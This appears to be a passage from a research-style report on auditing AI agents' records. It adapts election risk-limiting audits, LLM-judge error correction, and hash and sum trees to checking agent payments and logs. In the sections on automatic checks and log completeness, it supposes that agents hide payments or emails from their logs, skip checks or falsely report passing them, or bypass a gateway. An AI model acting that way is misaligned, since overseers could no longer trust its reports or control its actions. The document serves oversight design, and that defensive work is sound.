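Lee and colleagues also compare using a judge with estimating the rate from human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity improves on a human sample of the same size only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, and none did well enough to beat human labels alone. Violations by agents are usually much rarer than 17%. In the invented month, with a true rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate would have 32 times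 the variance of a simple count of the bad payments in the same human sample.

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every agent requires fewer labels, but Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this can reverse a comparison. He compared two models on biology questions, and the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. In one comparison, correcting the scores with shared error rates ranked the better model as the worse one with high confidence.

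Something similar can happen when a company updates its agent. If the new version writes longer explanations and the judge's false alarms rise from 2% to 3%, a month with no violations would appear to have a violation rate of 1.3%. The auditor needs new labels for each version, as with the samples in the previous section.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a second way to combine AI and human judgments. The model judges every record, and people check a random sample. The auditor then uses the average difference between the people's answers and the model's on that sample to correct the model's overall rate.

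Suppose the model flags 3.0% of the month's payments. In a random sample of 3,000, it flags 3.2%, and people find that 1.4% are bad. The estimate is

3.0% + (1.4% − 3.2%) = 1.2%

This is lower than the 1.4% from the human sample because the sample happened to contain too many flagged payments, and so probably too many bad ones. The auditor doesn't have to estimate the AI screen's sensitivity or specificity.

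A poor model can make this estimate worse than the human sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem with a multiplier, also called λ, that controls how much the model counts:

1.4% + λ × (3.0% − 3.2%)

If λ is 0, the auditor ignores the model, and if λ is 1, the formula gives the original method. The best value depends on the data. For the judge in this example, it would be about 0.34, which would give an estimate of 1.33%.

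The auditor could also use the flags to divide the payments into two groups and sample each group separately, as in the Medicare section. Here are the standard errors, in percentage points, for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity and 3,000 human checks:

| Method | True rate of 1.3% | True rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Flag rate corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 0.34 | 0.33 |
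| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged payments | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Sampling flagged and unflagged payments separately works best because the auditor can check flagged payments at a much higher rate. For a true rate of 1.3%, the best split is about 670 flagged and 2,330 unflagged payments, which is as precise as a random sample of more than 9,000. For a true rate of 0.1%, the figure of 0.03 makes the method look better than it is. Most samples of 2,330 unflagged payments would contain no bad ones, so the estimate would leave out the bad payments that the screen missed. By the rule of three, as many as 1,260 bad payments could be among the unflagged records even when the sample contains none.

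Lee and colleagues point out one advantage of the simple correction. It requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same, while prediction-powered inference requires human-checked records with the same mix of good and bad as the rest. An auditor using the correction can therefore plant known violations in test runs to measure the judge's sensitivity, provided they are as hard to recognize as real ones.

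*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of human labels. If the model's answers contain no information, the formulas become the same as the ordinary ones, so using the model doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

### Choosing which traces people review

A trace is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one run. People can read only a few traces, and researchers choose which ones to read in different ways.

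*Harness-Bench* (2026) drew a general sample of 5,600 agent runs for annotation. From each combination of model and supporting software, it took 20 runs with full marks and 60 without, and then drew at random within smaller groups. This gives annotators plenty of failures to study. It also kept each run's probability of selection, which makes it possible to weight the results back to the full pool.

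Selecting traces because models disagree about them is riskier. *AgentSim* (2026), a system for generating agent traces, has one model propose each step and two others review it. People see a step if the share of models outside the largest agreeing group exceeds 0.4. If all three models count, a single dissenter gives a share of 0.33, so people see the step only when all three models differ. This directs attention to confusing steps but hides mistakes the models share. The error rate in these steps is also a poor estimate of the error rate in the rest. An auditor using this kind of filter should add a random sample of the steps on which the models agreed.

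The auditor should also save the exact list from which the sample was drawn. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) selected its first 32 customer-service traces by a recorded hash procedure, which lets others repeat the draw. But the old record lists a pool of 416 traces, and the researchers could not establish how it relates to their later pool of 436. In an audit, each trace's probability of selection would then be uncertain.

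Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the AI judge's. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls human labels toward it. In an audit, this bias would make the judge look more accurate than it is, so the correction from the human sample would remove only part of its error.

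## Checking batch totals against ballots in election audits

Election officials publish totals from millions of paper ballots, and they have the most developed method for testing such totals by sampling. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot.

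Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, covering a US Senate race that the Democrat won by 12 percentage points. Texas says 16 states already use the method, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026).

### The risk limit

Colorado has run these audits since 2017, according to the Colorado Secretary of State. Colorado Regulations' *Post-election audit* defines the risk limit as the largest probability that the audit fails to detect and correct a wrong outcome.

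If the risk limit is 5% and the announced winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of continuing to a full hand count, which would identify the right winner. If the announced winner really won, an unlucky sample only makes the audit take longer. Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021) prove this guarantee in *RiLACS* for audits that test the evidence after every ballot, much like the betting test in the previous section. The guarantee holds only if the paper ballots are a trustworthy record of the votes.

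The risk limit is not the chance that the winner is wrong, and it doesn't measure whether individual votes were counted accurately. The Georgia Secretary of State claims in *Audits Confirm 100% Accuracy in Special Election Runoff Outcome* that the state's audits give "100% confirmation that every vote was counted accurately". No risk-limiting audit can confirm that, because it could pass with hundreds of misread ballots if there were too few to change the winner.

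States choose their own risk limits. Colorado used 3% in 2025. Georgia's law allows up to 6% in 2026 and up to 5% from 2028, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*.

### Polling ballots, comparing batches and comparing single ballots

Officials can run the audit in three ways, depending on how much detail the counting machines provide. The table gives the approximate work for Connecticut, with 1.7 million ballots, a 5% risk limit and a 1% margin (the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots).

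| Design | What officials need from the machines | Ballots to read | If the margin halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot polling | Only the announced result | 88,600 | Four times as many |
| Batch comparison | A subtotal for each batch | More than 500,000 | Twice as many |
| Ballot comparison | A record of each ballot, and a way to find that ballot | 1,200 | Twice as many |

The figures for the two comparison designs come from *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026). The polling figure follows from a formula in that paper, for a 90% chance of finishing in one round.

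Polling resembles an opinion poll of the ballots. With a 1% margin, the winner has 50.5% of the votes, and the audit has to distinguish that from 50%. The standard error of a sample of n ballots is about 50/√n percentage points. To make half a point equal to three standard errors, officials need

n = (3 × 50 / 0.5)² = 90,000

In a ballot comparison, officials check each selected ballot against the machine's record of it. If the records are right, every difference is zero, however close the race. The auditor therefore looks for errors, as in a financial audit, and needs far fewer ballots.

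Larimer County in Colorado compared 208 of its 191,186 ballot cards with their recorded votes in November 2025 and found no discrepancies, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Larimer County Audit Report* (2025). The closest audited contest listed was a county ballot issue that failed by 6,859 votes, a margin of 3.59%. Recording a yes as a no changes the margin by two votes, so at least 3,430 records would have to be wrong to reverse the result. That is 1.8% of the cards, and the chance that 208 random draws would miss all of them is about 2.3%, below the county's 3% risk limit.

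In Colorado's audit plans, the number of ballots to check is about 7.3 divided by the margin. For the 2022 Republican primary for governor, with a margin of 3.74%, the Colorado Secretary of State planned to check about 195 of 1,073,075 records. A contest in Adams County with a similar margin needed 210 of 57,962. Most of the 7.3 comes from the 3% risk limit and the fact that one bad record can change the margin by two votes, since 2 × ln(1/0.03) ≈ 7.0. The rest is an allowance that keeps a single two-vote error from forcing a full count.

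### Georgia's count of 442 batches

Georgia used batch comparison for the 2024 presidential race, which had a margin of 2.2%. Officials in all 159 counties hand counted randomly selected batches and compared the results with the machines' totals. They counted 442 batches containing 753,651 ballots, and 381 matched exactly. The differences in the other 61 were within the expected margin of error, according to *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy* (2024), Georgia CEO's reprint of the state's announcement. The audit confirmed the outcome at a 5% risk limit.

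Fuller and colleagues estimate that the counting took 5,234 hours, at 25 seconds a ballot. With a record of each ballot and a way to find the selected ones, an audit using Colorado's formula would have required checking about 330 ballots, even with Colorado's stricter limit.

Finding a particular ballot is often the hard part. When voters scan their ballots at the polling place, the ballots fall into a bin in random order, which protects the secrecy of the vote. Some scanners print a number on each ballot, but officials still have to look through half a batch, on average, to find the right one. An operator whose agent payments are in a searchable database doesn't have this problem.

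Batch comparison also makes the results harder to interpret. Georgia's batches averaged about 1,700 ballots, which gave people many chances to miscount, so a difference could be their mistake rather than the machine's. The problem varies from audit to audit. In 2025, 327 of 328 batches matched, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Georgia's 2025 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2025). Single ballots leave less room for miscounting. Boulder County (2025) reported no discrepancies among 93 cards, and Larimer also reported none.

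Errors that cancel out within a batch don't change who wins an election, but an auditor who wants to know how often an agent misreads invoices has to compare individual payments.

### Publishing before drawing

An audit is easy to cheat if the people who produced the totals know in advance which ballots will come up. Colorado's rules prevent this mainly through the order of the steps:

| When | Step | What it prevents |
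|---|---|---|
| Day 10 after the election | Each county finishes its count and uploads its records and its list of batches | Changing a record after learning which ballots the audit will check |
| Day 13 | Members of the public roll ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit random seed | Choosing convenient ballots |
| Day 13, by midnight | The state uses the seed to select ballots and publishes the selection | Replacing an awkward ballot with another |
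| The following days | Two people from different parties retrieve the ballots, or watch staff do so, and check the seals on the containers | Switching the paper |

Suppose Larimer had drawn the seed before uploading its records, and a dishonest clerk had falsified 3,430 of them. Only three or four of the false records would be among the 208 selected. The clerk could correct those few and pass the audit with the wrong result.

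Keeping the records secret until people have read the ballots would be just as bad, because the county could then change its records to match. Colorado makes counties upload a hash with each file, so anyone holding the hash can detect a later change. The Colorado Secretary of State publishes the hashes, the lists of batches and a video of the dice rolls. Because the hashes fix the ballot records in advance, the state can wait to publish the records until counties have removed votes that might identify a voter.

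The people who read the ballots should also be independent of the count. In Colorado, the parties nominate these readers, and where practicable nobody who helped resolve unclear ballots during the count serves as one. The readers report the marks on each ballot, and the state compares their report with the machine's record.

Officials can roll the dice themselves, as long as nobody can predict the number or secretly roll again. Ten state employees rolled them on a livestream for Pennsylvania's audit of the 2026 governor's race, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

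### The ballot manifest

Before officials can draw ballots at random, they need to know how many exist and where they are. The audit's sampling frame is a ballot manifest, which lists every batch, the number of ballots in it and the container that holds it. Colorado requires counties to keep the manifest independently of the voting system and to check before the draw that the number of ballot cards in it matches the number of records the machines have.

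Even small mistakes in a manifest can make an audit point to the wrong winner. Fuller and colleagues give an example in which candidate L beats candidate W by 51 ballots to 49, and each candidate's ballots are in a separate batch. If the manifest swaps the two batch sizes, each is off by only about 4%, but officials draw from W's batch 51% of the time, and a large sample of ballots suggests that W won by two points.

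When officials can't find a selected ballot, they should assume the worst, as auditors do when a payment has no evidence of approval, so that losing evidence can't help the announced result. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner and the paper is missing, the audit treats the ballot as a vote for the loser. In an audit like Larimer's, one such two-vote error would raise the number of ballots to check from about 200 to about 390. If a paper ballot has no machine record, the audit assumes that the machine counted it for the winner.

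Counting the ballots for a manifest can take much longer than the audit itself. Fuller and colleagues estimate that counting California's 16 million ballots would take nearly 14,000 hours. They instead propose a statistical manifest, which combines a rough count that officials trust with a precise but untrusted count.

Officials first estimate the size of every batch to within about 5%, for instance by weighing it, and compare the estimates with the machines' counts to rule out large errors. They then draw batches at random, with larger batches more likely to be chosen, and count the ballots in those batches exactly. If every count is close enough to the machine's, then probably only a small share of the ballots are in batches with wrong sizes.

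The audit then needs a somewhat larger sample of ballots to allow for the remaining uncertainty. For California with a 3% margin, officials would count about 21,000 ballots for the manifest instead of 16 million. The number of ballots to compare would rise from 263 to 836, but the whole audit would take about 32 hours, 1/438 of the previous time.

These savings come from a model, not a real election. The test is also strict, because a single sampled batch with too large an error makes the audit inconclusive, and in a batch of 100 ballots, an error of one ballot is too large.

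A program can count agent payment records in seconds, but it is harder to find a count that the agent doesn't control. An auditor could use the traffic meter on a company's network for this, much as election auditors can weigh ballots. The meter doesn't show what each payment was for, but it could reveal that a batch record lists 2,000 API calls when the agent made 1,000. The auditor could then ask sellers for exact counts of a few batches.

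Fuller and colleagues also reverse the usual comparison, in which officials choose a record and search for its ballot. In their method, officials pick a paper ballot at random, read the number printed on it and look up the record. This avoids the search for a particular ballot, but it works only if the numbers are unique. If many ballots carry the same number, they all lead to one record, and the other records can contain invented votes that the audit will not check. The method therefore includes a test for repeated numbers.

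An auditor who starts from sellers' invoices and looks up the agent's records should likewise check that no two invoices lead to the same record. If two $2 invoices lead to the same $2 record, the agent's list could include a $2 payment that never happened, and its total would still look right.

### The invented month, by batch and by payment

An election has a natural limit on tolerable error, because mistakes matter only if they could change the winner. The invented month has no such limit, so the auditor has to choose one. This example uses the same 2% as before, or $3,956, and assumes that each of the 500 batches has a recorded value of $395.60.

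A batch can't be overstated by more than its whole recorded value. If the month's total is overstated by 2%, at least 10 of the 500 batches must therefore be wrong, and a random draw misses them with a probability of at most 0.98. The chance that n independent draws all miss them is at most 0.98^n. This first falls below 5% at 149 draws:

0.98^148 ≈ 0.0503

0.98^149 ≈ 0.0493

Some batches will come up more than once. On average, 149 draws from 500 batches select about 129 different ones:

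500 × (1 − (499/500)^149) ≈ 129

The auditor has to re-add each of these from outside evidence, such as the sellers' invoices, which means going through about 258,000 payments.

With a list of all 1,000,000 payments, the auditor can instead sample individual payments, with each payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount. This also takes 149 draws if every payment is correct, but the auditor checks only one payment per draw.

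The equivalent of ballot polling would be to estimate the month's spending from randomly chosen payments, without using any recorded amounts. A few large orders account for most of the money, so this hardly saves any work. The auditor would have to check about 925,000 payments to have a 90% chance of accepting a correct total.

| What the operator publishes before the draw | Payments to check | Hours at five minutes each |
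|---|---|---|
| The month's count and total | About 925,000 | 77,100 |
| 500 batch totals | About 258,000 | 21,500 |
| A list of every payment | At most 149 | 12.4 |

By this measure, the list saves nearly 21,500 hours of checking. If sellers can supply their invoices electronically, a program could re-add the 129 batches quickly, and the list would save much less labor. But re-adding them would still require sellers to hand over details of 258,000 payments instead of 149.

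The list has this value only if the operator finalizes it before the draw. In the section on sampling by money, the auditor started with batch totals and asked for the payments in a batch only after selecting a dollar from it. If the auditor selects the 120th dollar of a batch, a dishonest operator can then write a list that puts a genuine $150 order there and hides invented payments elsewhere. The list would still add up to the batch total of $395.60, and the selected order would have a valid invoice. The operator should therefore publish the full list, or at least a hash of it, before anyone draws a number.

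If one of the 149 payments has no invoice, the auditor should count its full amount as an error, and the month fails. An auditor who expects one missing invoice should plan for about 237 draws from the start.

### Where a payment differs from a ballot

A paper ballot exists outside the software that counts it, so people can still check the voter's mark if a machine misreads it. But an agent's log entry often comes from the same software as the total, so an invented $150 order would appear in both. The auditor therefore has to check the selected payments against sellers' invoices or the bank statement.

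Georgia also runs a check that is closer to reading an agent's log. After the November 2026 election, a company reviewed images of the ballots and found 204 discrepancies among 4.2 million ballots cast, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). The risk-limiting audit covered 1,050,204 ballots, about a quarter as many, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). But the images come from the scanning equipment. If a scanner saved a false image and counted the same false vote, the image review would miss the error, while a hand count of the paper could catch it.

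Paper ballots aren't always independent of software. Georgia's touch-screen machines print each voter's ballot, with a list of choices for people to read and a code for the scanner. A hand count of the printed choices can catch a wrong code. But if the machine prints the wrong choices and the voter doesn't notice, the hand count will repeat the mistake. A receipt that an agent writes for its own purchase is similarly weak evidence unless the seller or the buyer checks it at the time.

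Payments are easier to check than ballots in one respect. Because votes are secret, officials can't ask a voter whether a ballot is right, but an auditor can ask a seller about a payment.

The two kinds of audit differ most in practice when the sample isn't convincing. Election officials can count every ballot, and the risk limit depends on their willingness to do so. A company is unlikely to spend 83,000 hours checking every payment in the invented month. It could still refuse to accept the total, or withhold payment until the operator supplies better evidence. But the 5% limit would then apply only to the chance of accepting a total overstated by 2% or more, and wouldn't guarantee that anyone corrects the total.

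## Cryptographic commitments to a total

An operator can commit to a list of payments before an audit by publishing its hash, as Colorado does with its counties' ballot records. A hash is typically 32 bytes long, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows how to find two records with the same hash. But if the operator hashes a file of 1,000,000 payments as a whole, an auditor needs the entire file to check one payment. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the auditor needs only that payment and about 20 hashes.

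### A hash tree of four payments

Suppose a batch contains a $150 order, two $2 data purchases and a one-cent API call, in that order. The operator hashes each record together with a random number, which stops outsiders from guessing a record and testing the guess. This gives h1, h2, h3 and h4. The operator then hashes these values in pairs and hashes the two results:

h12 = H(h1, h2)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

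root = H(h12, h34)

The operator publishes only the root. Changing any payment would change its hash, the hash above it and the root.

To check that the batch includes payment 3, the seller who received it needs h4, h12 and the payment's random number. The seller computes h3 from its own record and the random number, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h34 with h12. If the result matches the published root, the payment is in the tree. The hashes the operator supplies, h4 and h12, are called an inclusion proof.

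Doubling the number of payments adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings cover 1,048,576 payments, so an inclusion proof for the invented month takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

### Adding the amounts

This root commits the operator to the entries, but the operator could still publish a false total next to it. In a sum tree, every point also includes the sum of the payments below it. Here the sums are $152.00 and $2.01 for the two pairs, and $154.01 for the root.

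Gregory Maxwell proposed this design for cryptocurrency exchanges in 2014, around the time the Mt. Gox exchange collapsed with 744,000 bitcoins missing. In this proof of liabilities, an exchange publishes the root with the total it owes its customers, and each customer checks that the tree includes their balance. The exchange must separately prove that it holds enough assets to cover the total.

The original design had a serious flaw, as Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities*, explain. Each hash covered the sum of the two amounts below it, but not the amounts themselves:

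H(v1 + v2, h1, h2)

The operator could therefore tell the two sellers different things:

| Check by | Own amount | Claimed amount of the other payment | Claimed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of payment 1 | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| Seller of payment 2 | $2 | $148 | $150 |

Both sellers compute the same hash, and $2 has disappeared from the total. An operator who repeated the trick at every level could report $150 for the whole invented month instead of $197,800, and every seller's check would still pass. The repair is to hash both amounts separately:

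H(v1, v2, h1, h2)

The two versions now produce different hashes, so at least one of them can't match the root. In 2020, Chalkias and colleagues wrote that Maxwell's scheme was still dominant in the industry.

Sellers must also reject any proof that contains a negative amount, because a fake entry of −$50 would lower the total by $50. Every entry needs a unique identifier. *Xiezhi*, a 2026 design for exchanges by Deng and Clark, describes how an exchange could include one balance in its total and show it to two customers who are owed the same amount. The invented month has 980,000 payments of exactly one cent, so without identifiers one entry could stand in for thousands of calls.

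A sum tree also makes it easier to sample by dollar amount. Suppose the auditor draws dollar 151 of the four-payment batch. The first two payments total $152, so the dollar is in that pair. The first payment is only $150, so the dollar belongs to payment 2. For the invented month, the operator would reveal about 20 hashes and sums for each of the 149 selected dollars, and the auditor would not need the full list. If the operator had inflated a sum without payments to support it, a dollar drawn from the inflated part would not trace to any payment, and the auditor would count it as an error.

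Exchanges don't usually need this kind of sampling because they gain nothing by overstating what they owe. But an operator that bills a client for its agents' spending gains by inventing payments, and an invented payment has no seller to dispute it.

### Customers' checks as a sample

Customers' checks work against omissions. If a share c of customers check at random and the exchange leaves out t of them, Chalkias and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping notice is at most

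(1 − c)^t

This is the formula for the chance that a random sample misses every bad payment, except that here the customers do the sampling. If 1% of customers check and the exchange leaves out 300 customers, the chance that none of those 300 checks is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the checks have about a 95% chance of catching the exchange.

The formula counts customers rather than entries, so if the 300 omitted payments all went to one seller and 1% of sellers check, the chance of detection is only 1%.

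It also assumes that the operator can't guess who will check. The trading firm Jump Crypto modeled what happens when it can, in *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022). In the model, 5% of customers know how to check and each does so 20% of the time, for an overall rate of 1%. The table gives the number of customers an exchange could leave out with a 90% chance of escaping:

| Reduction in likely checkers among those left out | One complaint exposes it | Ten complaints needed | Fifty complaints needed |
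|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 624 | 4,122 |
| 50% | 21 | 1,246 | 8,240 |
| 90% | 105 | 6,223 | 41,183 |
| 99% | 1,054 | 62,214 | 411,795 |

Jump Crypto doesn't claim that these settings are realistic, but the settings show how easily the 95% figure drops. The chance of detecting 300 omissions falls to 26% with a 90% reduction and to 3% with a 99% reduction.

An exchange has good information for such guesses because customers usually get their proofs from its website. In Jump Crypto's most extreme example, the exchange takes a day to answer each request and rebuilds the tree in the meantime to include whoever asked. Publishing the root in advance prevents this rebuilding, but the exchange can still leave out customers who have never checked. Chalkias and colleagues suggest private information retrieval, which lets a customer fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one.

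The table's other columns reflect how hard it can be to get a complaint taken seriously. A customer may have forgotten a recent trade, and an exchange can dismiss a few complaints as mistakes. Customers usually have no cryptographic evidence of what their balance should be. Sellers to agents have better evidence if they keep signed payment vouchers or receipts.

Some customers may not want to complain. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, describe a customer who lets an insolvent exchange record her balance as zero in return for being first in line to withdraw. She takes little risk, because she can later say she was a victim. They propose requiring a customer's signature to change her entry, so that she would have to sign away her claim to the balance. In their tests with 65,536 accounts, a prototype handled 369 updates per second, far more than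 the invented month's average of one payment every 2.6 seconds.

This would be less effective for agent payments, because a seller that has already been paid for a forbidden purchase loses nothing by signing a false entry, whereas the exchange's customer is still owed money.

### Automatic checks by agents

Software could check every receipt automatically. Jump Crypto suggests a browser extension that tracks a customer's trades and checks proofs in the background, which would also reduce false complaints. A seller's agent could do the same. Checking all 1,000,000 payments in the invented month would take about 20 million hashes, which an ordinary computer could compute in less than a minute.

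Even then, an operator that knows which sellers lack the software can leave out their payments. If 90% of sellers check everything, a randomly chosen seller has a 90% chance of catching an omission, but a seller known not to check has no chance. Sellers should also get the checking software from someone other than the operator, since one bug or back door could disable every check.

The agents under audit are poorly suited to run this check, because an agent that hides a payment from its log can also skip the check or falsely report that it passed. The seller's agent is a better choice because it has a separate record and, unless it is colluding, a reason to run the check.

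### Append-only logs and outside witnesses

A hash tree can also cover a log that keeps growing. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested, such as the false one for google.com that an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, obtained in 2011. Major browsers now expect a certificate to come with signed promises from log operators that they will include it in their logs.

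A log's operator must also show that it hasn't rewritten old entries. Suppose two payments join the earlier four. Their hashes combine into h56, and the new root is

H(old root, h56)

A reader who kept the old root needs only h56, the consistency proof, to confirm that the new log begins with the same four payments. If the operator had changed payment 2, hashing the old root with h56 would not produce the new root. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20.

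Consistency proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show an auditor one version of the month's records and a seller another, each with valid proofs, and neither party would notice unless they compared roots.

Witnesses can make that comparison for them. A witness is an outside party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. It doesn't check whether the entries are true. Suppose readers accept a root only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The operator therefore can't show readers two versions unless a witness is dishonest or compromised.

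Logs can also fail by accident. In 2021, Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, recomputed the root of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log from its entries, and the result didn't match the root DigiCert had signed. One bit in one stored hash had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault. DigiCert couldn't produce an entry that matched the wrong hash, so it had to replace the log. Inclusion checks on other certificates would still have passed, because their proofs used the same wrong hash. Someone could find the fault only by checking that entry or, as Ayer's service did, every entry.

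### Keeping the amounts secret

A sum tree reveals some of the amounts in it. The seller of the $150 order learns that the payment next to it was for $2, and everyone learns the total. A zero-knowledge proof can convince a reader that the amounts add up correctly without revealing them.

One building block is a commitment that hides an amount v behind a random number r:

g^v × h^r

Here g and h are fixed public values in a system where nobody can work backwards to v. Multiplying the commitments for $150 and $2 gives

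g^152 × h^(r1 + r2)

which is a commitment to $152. Anyone can therefore add up hidden amounts. Since readers can no longer see a negative amount, the operator also has to prove that each amount lies within an allowed range.

These proofs used to take too much computation for large lists, and some still do. Mohamed and Karame report that Binance's system takes about a minute on a 32-core machine for 700 customers. At that rate, 1,000,000 entries would take about a day. Deng and Clark cite a Binance test in which 100 servers needed 1.5 days for 100 million accounts. They estimate that their own method would take the same servers less than 10 minutes.

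For 32-bit amounts, their proof is under 10 kilobytes and takes less than 8 milliseconds to verify, however many customers there are. Thirty-two bits are enough for payments of up to about $4,294, counted in millionths of a dollar. But Mohamed and Karame point out that the published code doesn't produce the proofs individual customers need to check their balances, so a complete system would have more overhead.

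Operators can also split the work into smaller proofs. *PoRv2*, a design from the security firm OtterSec, proves 512 accounts at a time and then combines the proofs in groups of eight. The invented month would need 1,954 initial proofs and another 281 to combine them into one.

If only the names are secret, ordinary addition is enough to check the total. *LPOR* (2026) proposes that exchanges publish every balance under a pseudonym, so that anyone can recompute the total. An operator could publish agent payments this way, although an unusual amount might reveal who bought what.

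### Receipts for agents

Several large exchanges already publish proofs of liabilities, and Certificate Transparency has been in use for years. The two 2026 proposals for agent records described here are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit and are not standards.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. This exposes a later change to a record in the middle of the log, but only if someone outside has kept the last hash, because otherwise the operator can rewrite the whole chain. The draft makes outside timestamps optional but recommends them for agents at its higher trust levels.

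Each agent session starts a new chain under this proposal, so the operator could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. Putting the last hash of every session into a numbered, witnessed log would make such a deletion detectable, but only for sessions that had already entered the log.

Hopley's draft for payment receipts links numbered rows in a similar way, with separate receipts for settlement and refunds. Hopley acknowledges that a dishonest operator could mark a payment as settled when it never became final, and then fail to record the reversal. A reader has to check the blockchain to detect this. If the seller received a different token from the one the buyer sent, the receipt also can't prove that the two were worth the same.

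All these methods prove that a total follows from the entries the operator committed to, but not that the entries are true or that the operator committed to all of them. If an agent records a $150 order as $1 before the operator builds the tree, every hash and sum will be correct, but the total will be $149 too low.

Recording the authorization decision before an agent acts can help. Sharif's draft requires this in high-risk systems for any action that changes something outside the agent. A payment gateway could enforce the rule by refusing to release money until it has a receipt from the log. But a payment made through another route may never enter the log.

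## Testing whether an agent's log is complete

To find actions missing from an agent's log, an auditor needs a record of the same actions from someone else. Zhao illustrates this comparison with records invented for teaching, about a firm whose agent emails documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email".

### A claim that an auditor can check

That sentence leaves open which rule the firm means, which emails count and who could confirm it. Zhao calls a claim auditable only when the parties have settled four things before anyone reads a record:

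| Element | The firm's claim, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the email goes out, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
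| Decision rule | Every delivery must have a valid grant |

A grant is a permission that the authorization server issues. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao defends these batch approvals by arguing that people who must approve every action separately may stop paying attention.

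The auditor can reach three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one email in scope broke the policy. It is supported if evidence shows that the records include every email in scope and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

### Five states of the evidence

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and has the approval step turned on. The auditor can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because the settings show only what the agent could send.

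In state B, three records agree about one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway logged delivery of the same attachment to the same recipient. This email followed the policy, but the claim is not supported until the auditor matches every other delivery in March to an approval.

State C contains the email from the first section, which a user confirmed in the chat window but the server has no grant for. The missing grant contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved the email. It doesn't show that the user never meant to send the email.

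In state D, the agent's log shows no grant for an email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so reporting a violation would be wrong. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and the lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, and it lists three emails. The gateway recorded four from the same account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor cannot judge the fourth email until another record shows who sent it.

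### Why an intact log is not enough

Zhao proves what an agent's own log cannot show by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records. Suppose the agent's log lists two approved emails. In one history, the agent sent only those two. In the other, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only this log can't tell which history happened, and so can't tell whether the agent sent only approved emails. Answering "supported" to that claim would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the auditor has to answer "undecidable".

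By the same reasoning, a verdict of "supported" requires three conditions. One is coverage by an independent record, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through. The record must be one that would look different if the agent had taken one more forbidden action.

Another is authorization tied to the action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. If the server's log shows only that a person approved "an email", the agent could have gotten approval to email a letter to the firm's lawyer and then emailed a contract to a newspaper.

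An agent's log can be incomplete even if no one has tampered with it. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries in a log, but if the agent sends an email without logging it, the hash chain stays intact.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an agent may find a way around the gateway. The proofs also assume that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. That assumption is reasonable for emails that break a policy, but not for payments, because some operators gain by inventing them.

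### Tracing in both directions

Zhao does not cover sampling or materiality (how large an error must be to matter). To add sampling, suppose the agent's log and the gateway's log each list 10,000 emails for March. The counts match, but 100 entries in the agent's log describe emails it never sent, and 100 emails in the gateway's log are missing from the agent's.

| Draw from | Look for a match in | Claim tested | Errors this can find |
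|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | The gateway's log | Occurrence | 100 invented entries |
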